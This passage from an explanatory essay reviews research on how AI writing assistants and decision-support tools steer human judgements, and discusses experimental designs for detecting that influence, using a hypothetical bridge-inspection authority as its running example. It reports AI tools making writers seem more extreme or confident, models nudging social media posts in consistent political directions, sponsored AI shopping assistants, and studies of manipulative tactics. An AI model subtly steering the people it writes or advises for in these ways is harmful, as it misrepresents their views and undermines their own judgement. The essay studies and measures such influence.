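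A bridge inspector who sees a suggested rating of 3 likewise decides whether a 3 is acceptable, and for many bridges either a 3 or a 4 would be acceptable.

### Approving a text that others read differently

A natural safeguard is to let people edit the tool's text until it expresses what they think. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

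Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and usually very little. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases. In about half of those, or a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did, which suggests they weren't choosing it only for its prose.

The researchers then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people without telling them AI might be involved. These readers rated the texts and their writers on 29 attributes and saw a systematic difference on every one. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also seemed less angry and better educated. These figures exclude cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so they describe texts people might plausibly have sent.

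The researchers call these differences distortions, but they are comparing the AI's version with the writer's own paragraph, which may poorly reflect what the writer thinks. Someone who writes awkwardly may know more than their prose suggests, so the AI's version could represent them more accurately. This defence is less convincing when the AI's version is more extreme, which most writers said they wouldn't want.

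People can approve a text that misrepresents them because they would accept many different texts. Suppose a writer's position is 70 on the scale, and they would accept any paragraph that reads as 60 to 80. If a model always writes paragraphs that read as 75, this writer will approve, and so will others with a similar range. As a group, the writers will then seem more extreme than they are. If they had written for themselves, some would have overstated their positions and others understated them, and much of the error would have cancelled out.

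When people approve a text written for them, their approval is good evidence that it contains nothing they would refuse to sign, but much weaker evidence that it says what they would have said or that readers will understand it as they meant it. Showing people how a machine has interpreted their input is therefore a limited safeguard. An inspector who has misread the scale will probably notice when shown the interpretation, but could easily approve a sentence that slightly overstates their certainty.

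Röttger and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. In a second study with 669 new writers, they tested pop-up notices warning, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. In a third study, instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. The added extremity fell by about 55 percent when the AI wrote several versions and the researchers kept the one that a separate model predicted would distort the writer's stance least. But writers then preferred the AI's version in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent, probably because the selected versions also made them sound less confident and less clear.

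A company that judges its writing tool by how often people accept its text would therefore have a reason to keep the distortion. The researchers suspect the distortion arose in a similar way, since companies train models to produce text that human raters like.

### A drug company's alert in the doctor's software

The clearest case of deliberate steering involves Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave free health-records software to tens of thousands of doctors and other health care providers in the United States. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the software included three alerts about pain. The first asked for a pain score, the second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with repeated or chronic pain, and the third called for a treatment plan. The plan came with an alphabetical menu that listed opioids between non-drug treatments, such as physical therapy, and the entry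 "pain resolved".

A drug manufacturer had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which the court papers describe as more dangerous than immediate-release opioids and more profitable for the manufacturer. The court papers call the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", and *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) identifies it as Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid OxyContin. Practice Fusion admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) that the manufacturer's marketers helped design the alerts. New federal guidelines recommended preferring non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and starting with immediate-release opioids if a patient needed opioids. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and left those recommendations out of the alerts.

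Every entry on the menu was a real treatment. The program steered doctors through the choice of which patients triggered an alert, and by listing extended-release opioids on an equal footing with safer options. Doctors could not see who had paid for the menu. The manufacturer warned in a planning document that the program "can not look as if we are causing a change in Rx" (prescriptions).

The court documents support the claim that the alerts increased opioid prescribing, though the size of the increase is somewhat uncertain. Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts went off about 230 million times, and that providers who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. In the charging document, the US Department of Justice (2020) infers from this difference that the alerts led to "tens of thousands" of extra prescriptions. The inference assumes that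 the two groups would otherwise have prescribed at the same rate. But the alerts went off for patients in pain, so the doctors who saw them may have had more patients who would have been given opioids anyway.

The two companies told the public something different, presenting a symposium poster that showed the share of treatment plans that included opioids had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 percent. But the alerts had also greatly increased the number of plans, so the number that included opioids could still have risen. The poster didn't analyse actual prescriptions or mention the sales target.

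In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The rest settled civil claims, some of them about thirteen other sponsored alerts. Those claims are allegations, except for the conduct the company admitted in the criminal case.

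The documents contain little about what doctors noticed. In the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), a dermatologist who had used the software for five years says she doesn't recall seeing such an alert. She may have forgotten it, or her patients may rarely have triggered it. Doctors who chose an opioid from the menu presumably regarded that as a clinical decision, though nobody seems to have asked them.

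Prictor points out that such software is lightly regulated on the grounds that the doctor is responsible for the final decision, which leaves individual doctors to spot bad recommendations. In this case, they would have had to detect an influence that two companies were working to hide.

### Tools that nobody meant to slant

Williams-Ceci's team and Bhat's used assistants set up to take one side, but most writing tools have no such instructions. Bhat and colleagues argue that the process is the same either way, because any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer. They seem right about the process, since people will still read a suggestion before finishing their own thought and accept it if they broadly agree. The size of the effect may differ, though, because an ordinary tool may lean only slightly, or lean differently from one topic to the next.

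There is good evidence that ordinary tools change what people express. Nobody told the three models in the study by Röttger and colleagues to exaggerate, yet on almost every measure they all shifted readers' impressions of the writers in the same direction. The shifts were smaller, but still present, when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph rather than from only a rating or a list of reasons. The study did not measure whether the writers' own opinions changed. The evidence here for changed opinions comes from tools that researchers slanted on purpose.

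It is also hard to predict which way AI will unintentionally shift the opinions in a text. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model however they liked. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem *more* opinionated. The difference may be partly because people without a firm view were more willing to let the model write. The tasks also differed, because Röttger's models received the writer's position and had to express it. A user who has learned that AI makes people sound extreme could therefore watch for stronger opinions and miss a shift toward neutrality.

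In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had models from five families improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) summarise the work in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. They report that the models tended to push posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when told to keep the original meaning. The researchers also recreated a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok explains posts, and found that it was more supportive of posts opposing abortion than of posts defending abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", which may have been written without abortion in mind.

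Unintended steering can be harder to stop than deliberate steering. Investigators could find emails about sales targets at Practice Fusion, but a bias that nobody planned leaves no such evidence of intent. It can also spread further, because many people use the same few models.

The bridge authority's greatest risk may be a wording tool that makes every inspector sound sure. In Röttger's study, the AI raised apparent confidence by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident, but by fewer than 3 for those who already sounded confident. An inspector who writes that a crack "may be growing" might well approve "the crack is growing", since that is what they suspect. Software that scans remarks for urgency would then treat this report like one from a colleague who had measured the crack twice.

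## How to detect steering

If the bridge authority suspects that its tool is changing inspectors' grades, the two easiest checks are to ask the inspectors and to count how often they overrule the tool. But inspectors can't report an influence they didn't notice, and the count doesn't distinguish an inspector who deferred to the tool from one who would have given the same grade anyway.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared what changed people's minds with what they said had helped them. The 278 participants rated four Amazon products from the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and once more after reading the other. The summary had the larger influence in 27 to 28 percent of observations, but participants ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 percent. Some may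 have known that the summary swayed them but still found it unhelpful, so the gap may not be entirely due to unawareness. The rankings still matched the more influential source about two thirds of the time.

People's own reports can also overstate an influence. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the AI advisers more convincing than the human ones, but donations didn't differ between the groups.

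Like the adherence rate, a count of overrides doesn't show whether people relied on the advice or merely agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also makes this distinction. If inspectors keep the suggested grade in 82 of 100 reports, the authority needs to know how many of those grades would have been the same without the suggestion.

### Hiding half of the suggestions

The most direct way to detect steering is to use *held-back advice*, which the tool computes and records but, by random choice, does not show. Suppose the tool grades 1,000 reports and shows its grade for a random half. The inspectors' final grades match the tool's in 410 of the 500 shown cases (82 percent) and 300 of the 500 held-back cases (60 percent). Because the split was random, the two sets of bridges should be much alike, so showing the suggestions raised agreement by about 22 percentage points.

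Without the display, inspectors would have disagreed with the tool in 40 cases out of 100. The display removed 22 of those disagreements, or 55 percent. If *m₁* is the match rate in shown cases and *m₀* the rate in held-back cases, the share removed is

(m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀) = (0.82 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.55.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses essentially the same calculation to compare people who decided with and without AI advice.

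The 55 percent figure holds only if the display never turned a match into a mismatch. An inspector who resents the tool might change a grade just to show independence. If that happened in 3 reports out of 100, the display must have created 25 new matches to leave a net gain of 22. It would then have removed 25 of the 40 disagreements, or 62.5 percent. Sampling error aside, the true share can't be lower than 55 percent, but it could be much higher. The same two match rates would result if the display removed all 40 disagreements and created 18 new disagreements. Statisticians have the same problem when they study a treatment by randomly encouraging people to take it, because some people may do the opposite of what they are encouraged to do. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) applies that comparison to algorithmic advice.

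With 500 reports in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 16.5 to 27.5 points for the 22-point gap and roughly 45 to 65 percent for the 55 percent figure. Four times as many reports would halve the width of both intervals and let the authority detect smaller effects, but wouldn't make the assumption about mismatches any safer.

Breaking the gap down by inspector can show whether it comes from all of them or only some. If the authority has 20 inspectors with equal workloads, a gap of 22 points could mean that all of them give way in 55 percent of disagreements, or that 11 always accept the suggestion and nine ignore it. In the second case, the authority should find out what the 11 have in common, such as an office that telephones after every change. But each inspector supplied only about 50 reports, so the margin of error for one person is about 24 points either way. Even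 with 10,000 reports in total, it would be about 8 points, so comparing groups of inspectors, such as those with heavy and light workloads, is more practical.

The authority also has to decide which of the tool's outputs to hide. If the tool suggests wording to both groups and hides only the grade from one, the experiment measures the effect of displaying the grade. The suggested wording may also influence inspectors, but that effect won't appear in the difference between the groups.

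### A judge who saw the score in every other case

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court employees calculated risk scores for every arrested person, along with a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court). The judge received them only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew the next number, so prosecutors couldn't choose which cases the judge would see scores for.

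In the first year's data on 1,891 people, the scores seemed to have little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without the scores and 705 in the 948 cases with them.

But who received the bonds changed, even though the totals were equal. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the data to compare each decision with the recommendation for that person. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases where the judge did not see it and 75.5 percent where the judge did. The increase of 5.6 points had a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be chance. By the formula from the bridge example, the display removed about 19 percent of the disagreements. A bridge authority that monitored only its average grade could miss the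 same kind of change if the tool raised some grades and lowered others.

A larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, shows that frequent overrides don't rule out influence. According to Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, when the recommendation was to release, judges imposed cash bail in 52.7 percent of cases where it was withheld from them and 46.1 percent of cases where they saw it. Seeing the recommendation evidently made judges more lenient, even though they still rejected it nearly half the time.

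### Optional feedback for 20,000 conference reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, tested an advisory tool on the people who review its papers. Reviewers score each paper and describe its strengths and weaknesses, and the conference uses their reviews to decide which papers to accept. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which covered 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference.

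The organisers randomly assigned the papers to three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built from several language models posted private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. The suggestions covered vague criticisms that needed to be more specific, passages that might already answer the reviewer's questions, and unprofessional remarks.

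Reviewers updated 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback and 9.4 percent of the control reviews. Without the control group, the organisers might have credited the tool with all of the updates to reviews that got feedback. The 17-point gap is not a perfectly fair comparison. Another 3,521 reviews were selected for feedback but got none, mostly because they were already well written, and the control group still included reviews like them. Even if reviewers had updated none of those 3,521, the rate for all selected reviews would have been 22.4 percent, 13 points above the control group.

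Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, against 7 for the control group. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues note in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the 21-word average includes reviewers who ignored the feedback. Updated reviews grew by 80 words, but that figure isn't a reliable estimate of the feedback's effect on reviewers who used it, because those who submitted early were more likely to update and may have been more diligent anyway.

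The feedback had no detectable influence on the verdicts. Average score changes didn't differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3 percent for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8 percent for papers with none, which could be chance. The tool seems to have changed how reviewers explained their judgements more than the judgements themselves. Its designers intended this, since they withheld the scores from it and didn't want it to propose new criticisms. A tool that suggested scores might well have had a different effect.

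The system didn't produce feedback for the control reviews, so the study had no held-back advice in the full sense and can't show how many control reviewers made the improvements the system would have suggested. Computing and hiding that feedback would have cost roughly $11,000, at about 50 cents a review.

*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports how ICLR reviewers said they perceived AI feedback on their reviews and what they said they did with it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports another randomised experiment, at ICML.

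### Recording a judgement before the advice

ICLR also had the first version of every review, written before any feedback arrived. Recorded first judgements show who changed their answers and in which direction, which can't be learned from comparing the averages of two groups.

Glickman and Sharot used this design in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They first gave 50 people the task with the sad and happy faces, showing each group for half a second. Half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers. It amplified the slight bias, classifying 65 percent of new groups as more sad.

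Another 50 people then did the task. They judged 150 groups by themselves, then 300 more in the following way:

1. They gave their own answer.
2. They saw the network's answer to the same group.
3. They chose whether to change their own.

Participants changed their answer in 32.7 percent of the cases where the network disagreed with them and in 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. In a separate test without a partner, people changed their answers about 4 percent of the time, so having a second chance explains little of the effect.

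Some of the effect came from believing that the partner was an AI. People changed their answers in 11.3 percent of disagreements with another person, but in 31.8 percent when the researchers presented the human answers as an AI's. When they presented the network's answers as a person's, people changed theirs in only 16.8 percent.

This design needs fewer cases than holding advice back, because each person serves as their own comparison. However, asking for a first answer can change how people use the advice. An inspector who has already entered a 4 may defend it, or may think harder about the bridge than if a 3 had been on the screen from the start. The design is also hard to apply to writing, because suggestions can arrive while people are still working out what to say, as they did in the co-writing experiments.

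### When people carry the influence with them

Glickman and Sharot also found that people's first answers may not be independent. Before working with the network, people called 49.9 percent of the groups sad. While working with it, they called 56.3 percent sad in their *first* answers, and 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that group, so they must have picked up its bias from its earlier answers, which a count of changed answers would not detect.

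An unassisted retest can measure such learning. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had done a simulated medical classification task with a biased AI made the same errors when they continued without it. The tissue-sample experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used the same kind of retest. A bridge authority could have inspectors grade a set of bridges without the tool once a year. It would need a comparison group that had never used the tool. Inspectors may also be unusually careful if they know they are being tested. And a retest can't show how much inspectors defer to the tool's suggestions while using it.

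This learning contaminates the cases where advice is held back. Suppose inspectors who have never used the tool would match its grade in 50 percent of cases. After a year of using it, inspectors have learned to grade as it does, so they match it in 60 percent of held-back cases and 82 percent of shown ones. The experiment measures an effect of 22 points, but the tool's full effect is 32. The experiment misses the other 10 points because the authority treated the held-back cases as unaided judgement, although the inspectors had already learned from the tool.

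Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the effect of a suggestion may also depend on how often people get one. People like to be consistent, so an inspector who sees suggestions for only half of the bridges may largely ignore them. If inspectors accept the tool's grade in 55 percent of disagreements when they see it half the time, but would accept it in 70 percent if they always saw it, the experiment measures an effect of 22 points when full use would produce 28. The experiment could instead overstate the effect of full use if people tire of frequent alerts and respond less once every case comes with one.

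The Dane County experiment had only one judge, who saw scores for some cases and not for others. Its researchers tested whether earlier cases had affected later ones and found no evidence that they had. Raji and Liu reply that the test varies the order of the cases but not the share of cases with scores, so it can't detect an effect that depends on that share. They used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who responded more to scores the more of them they saw. Giving one judge all the scores and another none changed the estimated effect as much as tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. The simulated judges' behaviour was assumed, so the result shows only how large the error could be.

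One remedy is to randomise inspectors instead of cases, so that, for example, ten always see suggestions and ten never do. Because inspectors differ in strictness, this requires many more of them than randomising cases does to give an equally precise answer. Inspectors who share an office may also tell each other what the tool tends to suggest, which is a reason to randomise whole districts where possible.

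### Staggering when people start and stop

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people adapt over time. It proposes a design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at randomly assigned dates. If the bridge authority used this design for a year, its figures for one month might look like this.

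| Inspectors' experience of the tool | Grades that match it this month |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 50% |
| Using it for the first time | 70% |
| Used it all year | 82% |
| Used it until last month | 60% |

The tool immediately raises the match rate by 20 points, and a year of use adds another 12. Inspectors who have just lost the tool still match it 10 points more often than those who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi define these effects by outcome quality, but the same comparisons work for match rates. When quality is the measure, the last comparison shows whether people have lost or gained skill.

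The design needs many inspectors, because a year-long trial with a different group starting and stopping each month has 24 schedules, and one inspector on each is far too few for a reliable estimate. An authority that already plans to introduce the tool district by district can use a simpler version and draw lots for the order. Where the tool gives advice only above some score, researchers can compare cases just above and just below the cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky, though the result applies only to cases near the cut-off.

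### Varying the suggestion instead of hiding it

Some organisations can't withhold advice, perhaps because a missed warning could be fatal, but they can still vary it at random where two suggestions are equally defensible. Suppose experienced engineers would accept either a 3 or a 4 for 200 of the authority's bridges, and the tool randomly displays one of the two. Inspectors then enter a 4 for 70 percent of the bridges where it displayed a 4, and for 30 percent of those where it displayed a 3. Because the random choice carried no information about the bridges, the suggestion itself caused the gap of 40 percentage points.

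That makes the design good evidence of influence, but only for borderline cases. An inspector who accepts whatever grade is suggested for a borderline bridge may still reject a suggested 3 for a failing one. The design also can't show what inspectors would have entered without a suggestion. And the authority has to be sure that both grades are defensible, because only one of them results in a crew being sent.

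The order of information can be varied in the same way. In Wang and Goyal's Amazon experiment, AI summaries moved people's attitudes about half a point more on a five-point scale when they came before the customer reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. A shop that puts the summary at the top of the page therefore increases the summary's influence, even if the summary is accurate.

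### Looking for drift across a whole body of work

An organisation that has already given everyone the tool can compare its records from before and after. If half of all bridges used to get a 3 and two thirds do now, the tool may be drawing grades towards the middle. Other signs are reports that sound more alike and fewer people admitting they are unsure.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) used software to turn 75,800 ICLR reviews into lists of numbers that represent their content, then measured how similar reviews of different papers were. Fully AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, and all others 0.467. The difference is modest, and it concerns reviews AI wrote, not ones people wrote with its advice. But the same measure could show whether inspectors' remarks have become more alike since the wording tool arrived.

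A drop in "I don't know" answers may be a more sensitive sign. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy partly restored it. If the bridge form asks whether a crack has grown and offers "yes", "no" and "unknown", the authority could check whether inspectors choose "unknown" less often than before. An override count or match rate might not reveal this, since an inspector who moves from "unknown" to "no" may never have rejected a suggestion.

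Records like these can show that something has changed, but rarely why. A mild winter, new training or a different mix of bridges could also produce more 3s. The authority can track drift with little effort, so drift is most useful for deciding when to run an experiment.

Even when AI advice clearly caused people's judgments to converge, the convergence is not necessarily bad. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made people's choices more alike partly because it gave them useful information. If inspectors disagree because half of them misread the scale, they should agree more once a tool explains it.

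### Influence, unawareness and harm

A tool can influence people with or without their knowledge, and for better or worse, so influence, awareness and benefit each need separate evidence. Showing suggestions at random establishes influence by showing that final grades would have been different without them.

To show that people are unaware of the steering, the authority has to compare that measured influence with what they believe about it. Suppose inspectors in the shown group say that the suggestion changed their grade in 5 reports out of 100, while the experiment shows that it changed at least 22. The inspectors then left out at least 17 changes. Some may have noticed the influence and not wanted to admit it, so the authority should ask anonymously, though it still wouldn't know which changes they had left out.

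Glickman and Sharot made such a comparison in a second experiment, in which 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. Participants worked with an accurate algorithm, one whose estimates were consistently too high, and one with random errors. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the biased algorithm had increased the bias in their estimates as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

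Steering can have a strong influence even when few people detect it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found this in two experiments with 2,012 people, in which AI shopping assistants steered people towards sponsored products. But awareness doesn't always protect people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose AI adviser tailored its arguments to their circumstances reported feeling more influenced, but the adviser still changed their decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) therefore measures separately whether people spot a manipulative message and whether they do what it favours.

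To show harm, researchers need a standard the tool can't affect. Glickman and Sharot knew the correct answer for the dots, so they could tell that the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The courts had nothing comparable to check against for people who stayed in jail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues got around this with the random assignment in Dane County, which should have put about the same number of people who would offend on a signature bond into each group. If more of these people received a signature bond and offended in one group, about that many fewer must have received cash bail there. The same reasoning works for people who wouldn't have offended. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in the judge's error rate between the groups without knowing the rate itself. They found no significant change, although the recommendations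 had influenced the judge's decisions.

Some harm doesn't depend on the outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, counts how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and separately measures whether the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour by comparing them with people who had no contact with it. By the first measure, Practice Fusion's hidden sponsorship would have wronged doctors and patients even if no prescription had changed.

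To look for harm at the bridges, the authority could send an independent engineer to a random sample from both groups without showing the engineer the inspectors' grades or the tool's. If 75 percent of the grades were right in each group, the display would have changed about 110 of the 500 grades without making them more accurate overall. The authority could then use the engineer's notes to check whether the remaining errors left more failing bearings without a crew.

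## Design choices that keep advice open to refusal

Suppose the bridge authority's experiment shows that suggested grades change what inspectors sign without making the grades more accurate. The scheduler still needs numbers it can read, so the authority has to redesign the tool to provide them while letting inspectors decide what to report. A notice telling inspectors to be careful would probably achieve little, since warnings did not protect essay writers from the influence of a biased autocomplete.

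Researchers have directly tested two changes: asking people for their own judgement before they see advice, and giving advice only in selected cases. The evidence for leaving fields empty is less direct. The case for exception routes and against adherence targets rests mainly on argument.

### Requiring a grade without suggesting one

A bridge rating form can require a whole number from 1 to 5 without prefilling a 3. Unlike checking the number's format, prefilling a rating requires an opinion about the bridge. Designers easily combine the two because the same field can do both.

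Radiologists rate mammograms using a standard set of categories called BI-RADS. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Readers used the same categories throughout, so the harm came from the suggestions, not from having to pick a category. But comparing right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how the same readers would have done without one. The simulated product was wrong unusually often, in 12 of the last 40 cases.

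The tool does little harm by filling in fields whose correct values don't depend on it, such as a bridge's number or span length. Leaving these fields empty would only waste the inspector's time.

Some checks are harder to classify. If an inspector enters a grade of 2 but writes that the crack has grown since spring, software can flag the apparent inconsistency and prompt the inspector to say which is right, as Caterpillar's checker prompted authors to clarify "Clean Filters". Proposing a grade of 4 would go further by suggesting an answer. Even questions can push grades in one direction if they appear only for high grades, so they should appear for surprising grades at both ends of the scale.

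### Judging before seeing the advice

If suggestions anchor people, an obvious remedy is to have them judge before they see the suggestion. Vicente and Matute tested a version of this in the last of three experiments. Participants looked at pictures of "tissue samples" containing dark and light cells, and diagnosed an invented disease by deciding which colour was in the majority. A fictitious AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. It was reliable except on one kind of sample, with a 60–40 split, which it always got wrong. People working without the AI seldom got these wrong.

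In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. The second experiment, with 199 people, added a period of work without the AI. In the third, 197 people worked both with the AI and alone, some starting with the AI and others starting alone.

| Experiment | Order of work | Errors on misleading samples, first part | Second part |
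|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who started with the AI kept making its errors after it was gone, and they leaned in the same direction on evenly split samples, which it had never labelled. Vicente and Matute had expected that working alone first would protect people, but the error rate of those who did so rose from 7 to 37 percent once the AI was on, even though about four in five participants in that experiment noticed that it made mistakes. A bridge authority therefore can't train inspectors without the tool for a month and assume that they will resist its errors afterwards.

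During the assisted part, though, the label appeared on the screen with the sample, so nobody had to commit to an answer about it first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested that stricter requirement in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They had 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. For that case, 66 percent of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged afterwards.

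The advantage didn't last. When the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43 percent gave the right answer. In the group that had seen the AI first, 34 percent did at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result.

Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's answer and 58 had the right one, so the other 67 must have settled on "medium". A wrong suggestion can evidently lead people away from a correct answer even when they don't accept the suggestion. At the bridge authority, an inspector who thinks the answer is 4 and sees a suggested 2 might sign for a 3, and no crew would go out.

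Professionals seem to hold on to their first judgements more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because people defend an answer once they have committed to it. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) held on less firmly, giving an AI's estimate about half the weight in their final answers despite making an independent assessment first. Time pressure seemed to make this anchoring worse.

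Judging first can also reduce how much people benefit from good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through diagnostic cases with an AI. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85 percent on average, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the AI, doctors scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who had the AI from the start scored about 9 points higher than those who answered first.

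The same trial found that the doctor's answers also anchored the AI, even though it had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases where it received those answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it had only the case. The bridge tool should therefore compute its grade before it has access to the inspector's, because otherwise their agreement may mean only that the tool copied the inspector.

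Recording an inspector's first judgement is useful even if the inspector later changes it. If an inspector enters a 4, sees a suggested 3 and signs for a 3, software can send the report to an engineer because the change crossed the threshold for sending a crew. The form should also show photographs and the last report before any suggested grade. In a shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, customer reviews could displace a first impression formed from an AI summary, but a summary couldn't displace one formed from the reviews.

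### Advising only where it helps

A system that always shows advice will sometimes show it to people who would have done better alone. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports that, in an earlier dataset, people's own predictions were more accurate than an algorithm's in 36 percent of cases. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made people less accurate.

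Noti and Chen therefore trained a second model to determine when to show the advice. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each estimated how likely 50 defendants were to break the terms of their release. Workers always gave their own estimate first. The second model, trained on 6,250 estimates by other people, displayed the algorithm's prediction only when it calculated that the prediction was likely to be closer to the truth than the worker's estimate. It displayed the prediction in 37 percent of cases.

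The final estimate scores 1 − *e*², where *e* is the gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none). A 30 percent estimate of risk for a defendant who commits no violation scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The simpler linear score is 1 − *e*.

| When workers saw the advice | Score (1 − e²) | Linear score (1 − e) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.578 |
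| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the second model chose to show it | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.653 |

No real system could achieve the result in the last row, because that would require knowing the outcome in advance. Withholding advice at random did no better than always giving it, so the gain came from choosing when to advise, not from advising less often.

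Selective advice also preserved workers' willingness to predict zero risk, which the algorithm never did. Workers without advice predicted zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and those predictions were more accurate than their others. Workers who always saw the advice almost never predicted zero, while those with selective advice still did so 11 percent of the time. Constant suggestions could similarly teach bridge inspectors to disregard a jolt that the tool cannot detect.

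Selective advice improved the scores, but it also shifted errors from false alarms toward misses. If estimates above 30 percent count as "high risk", it cut false alarms from 38 to 23 percent of the defendants who kept to their terms, but raised misses from 42 to 51 percent of those who broke them. About a third of the defendants broke their terms. At that rate, constant advice becomes the better choice once a miss does a little over three times as much harm as a false alarm, and missing a failing bearing could easily do more harm than that. The workers also had no experience as judges.

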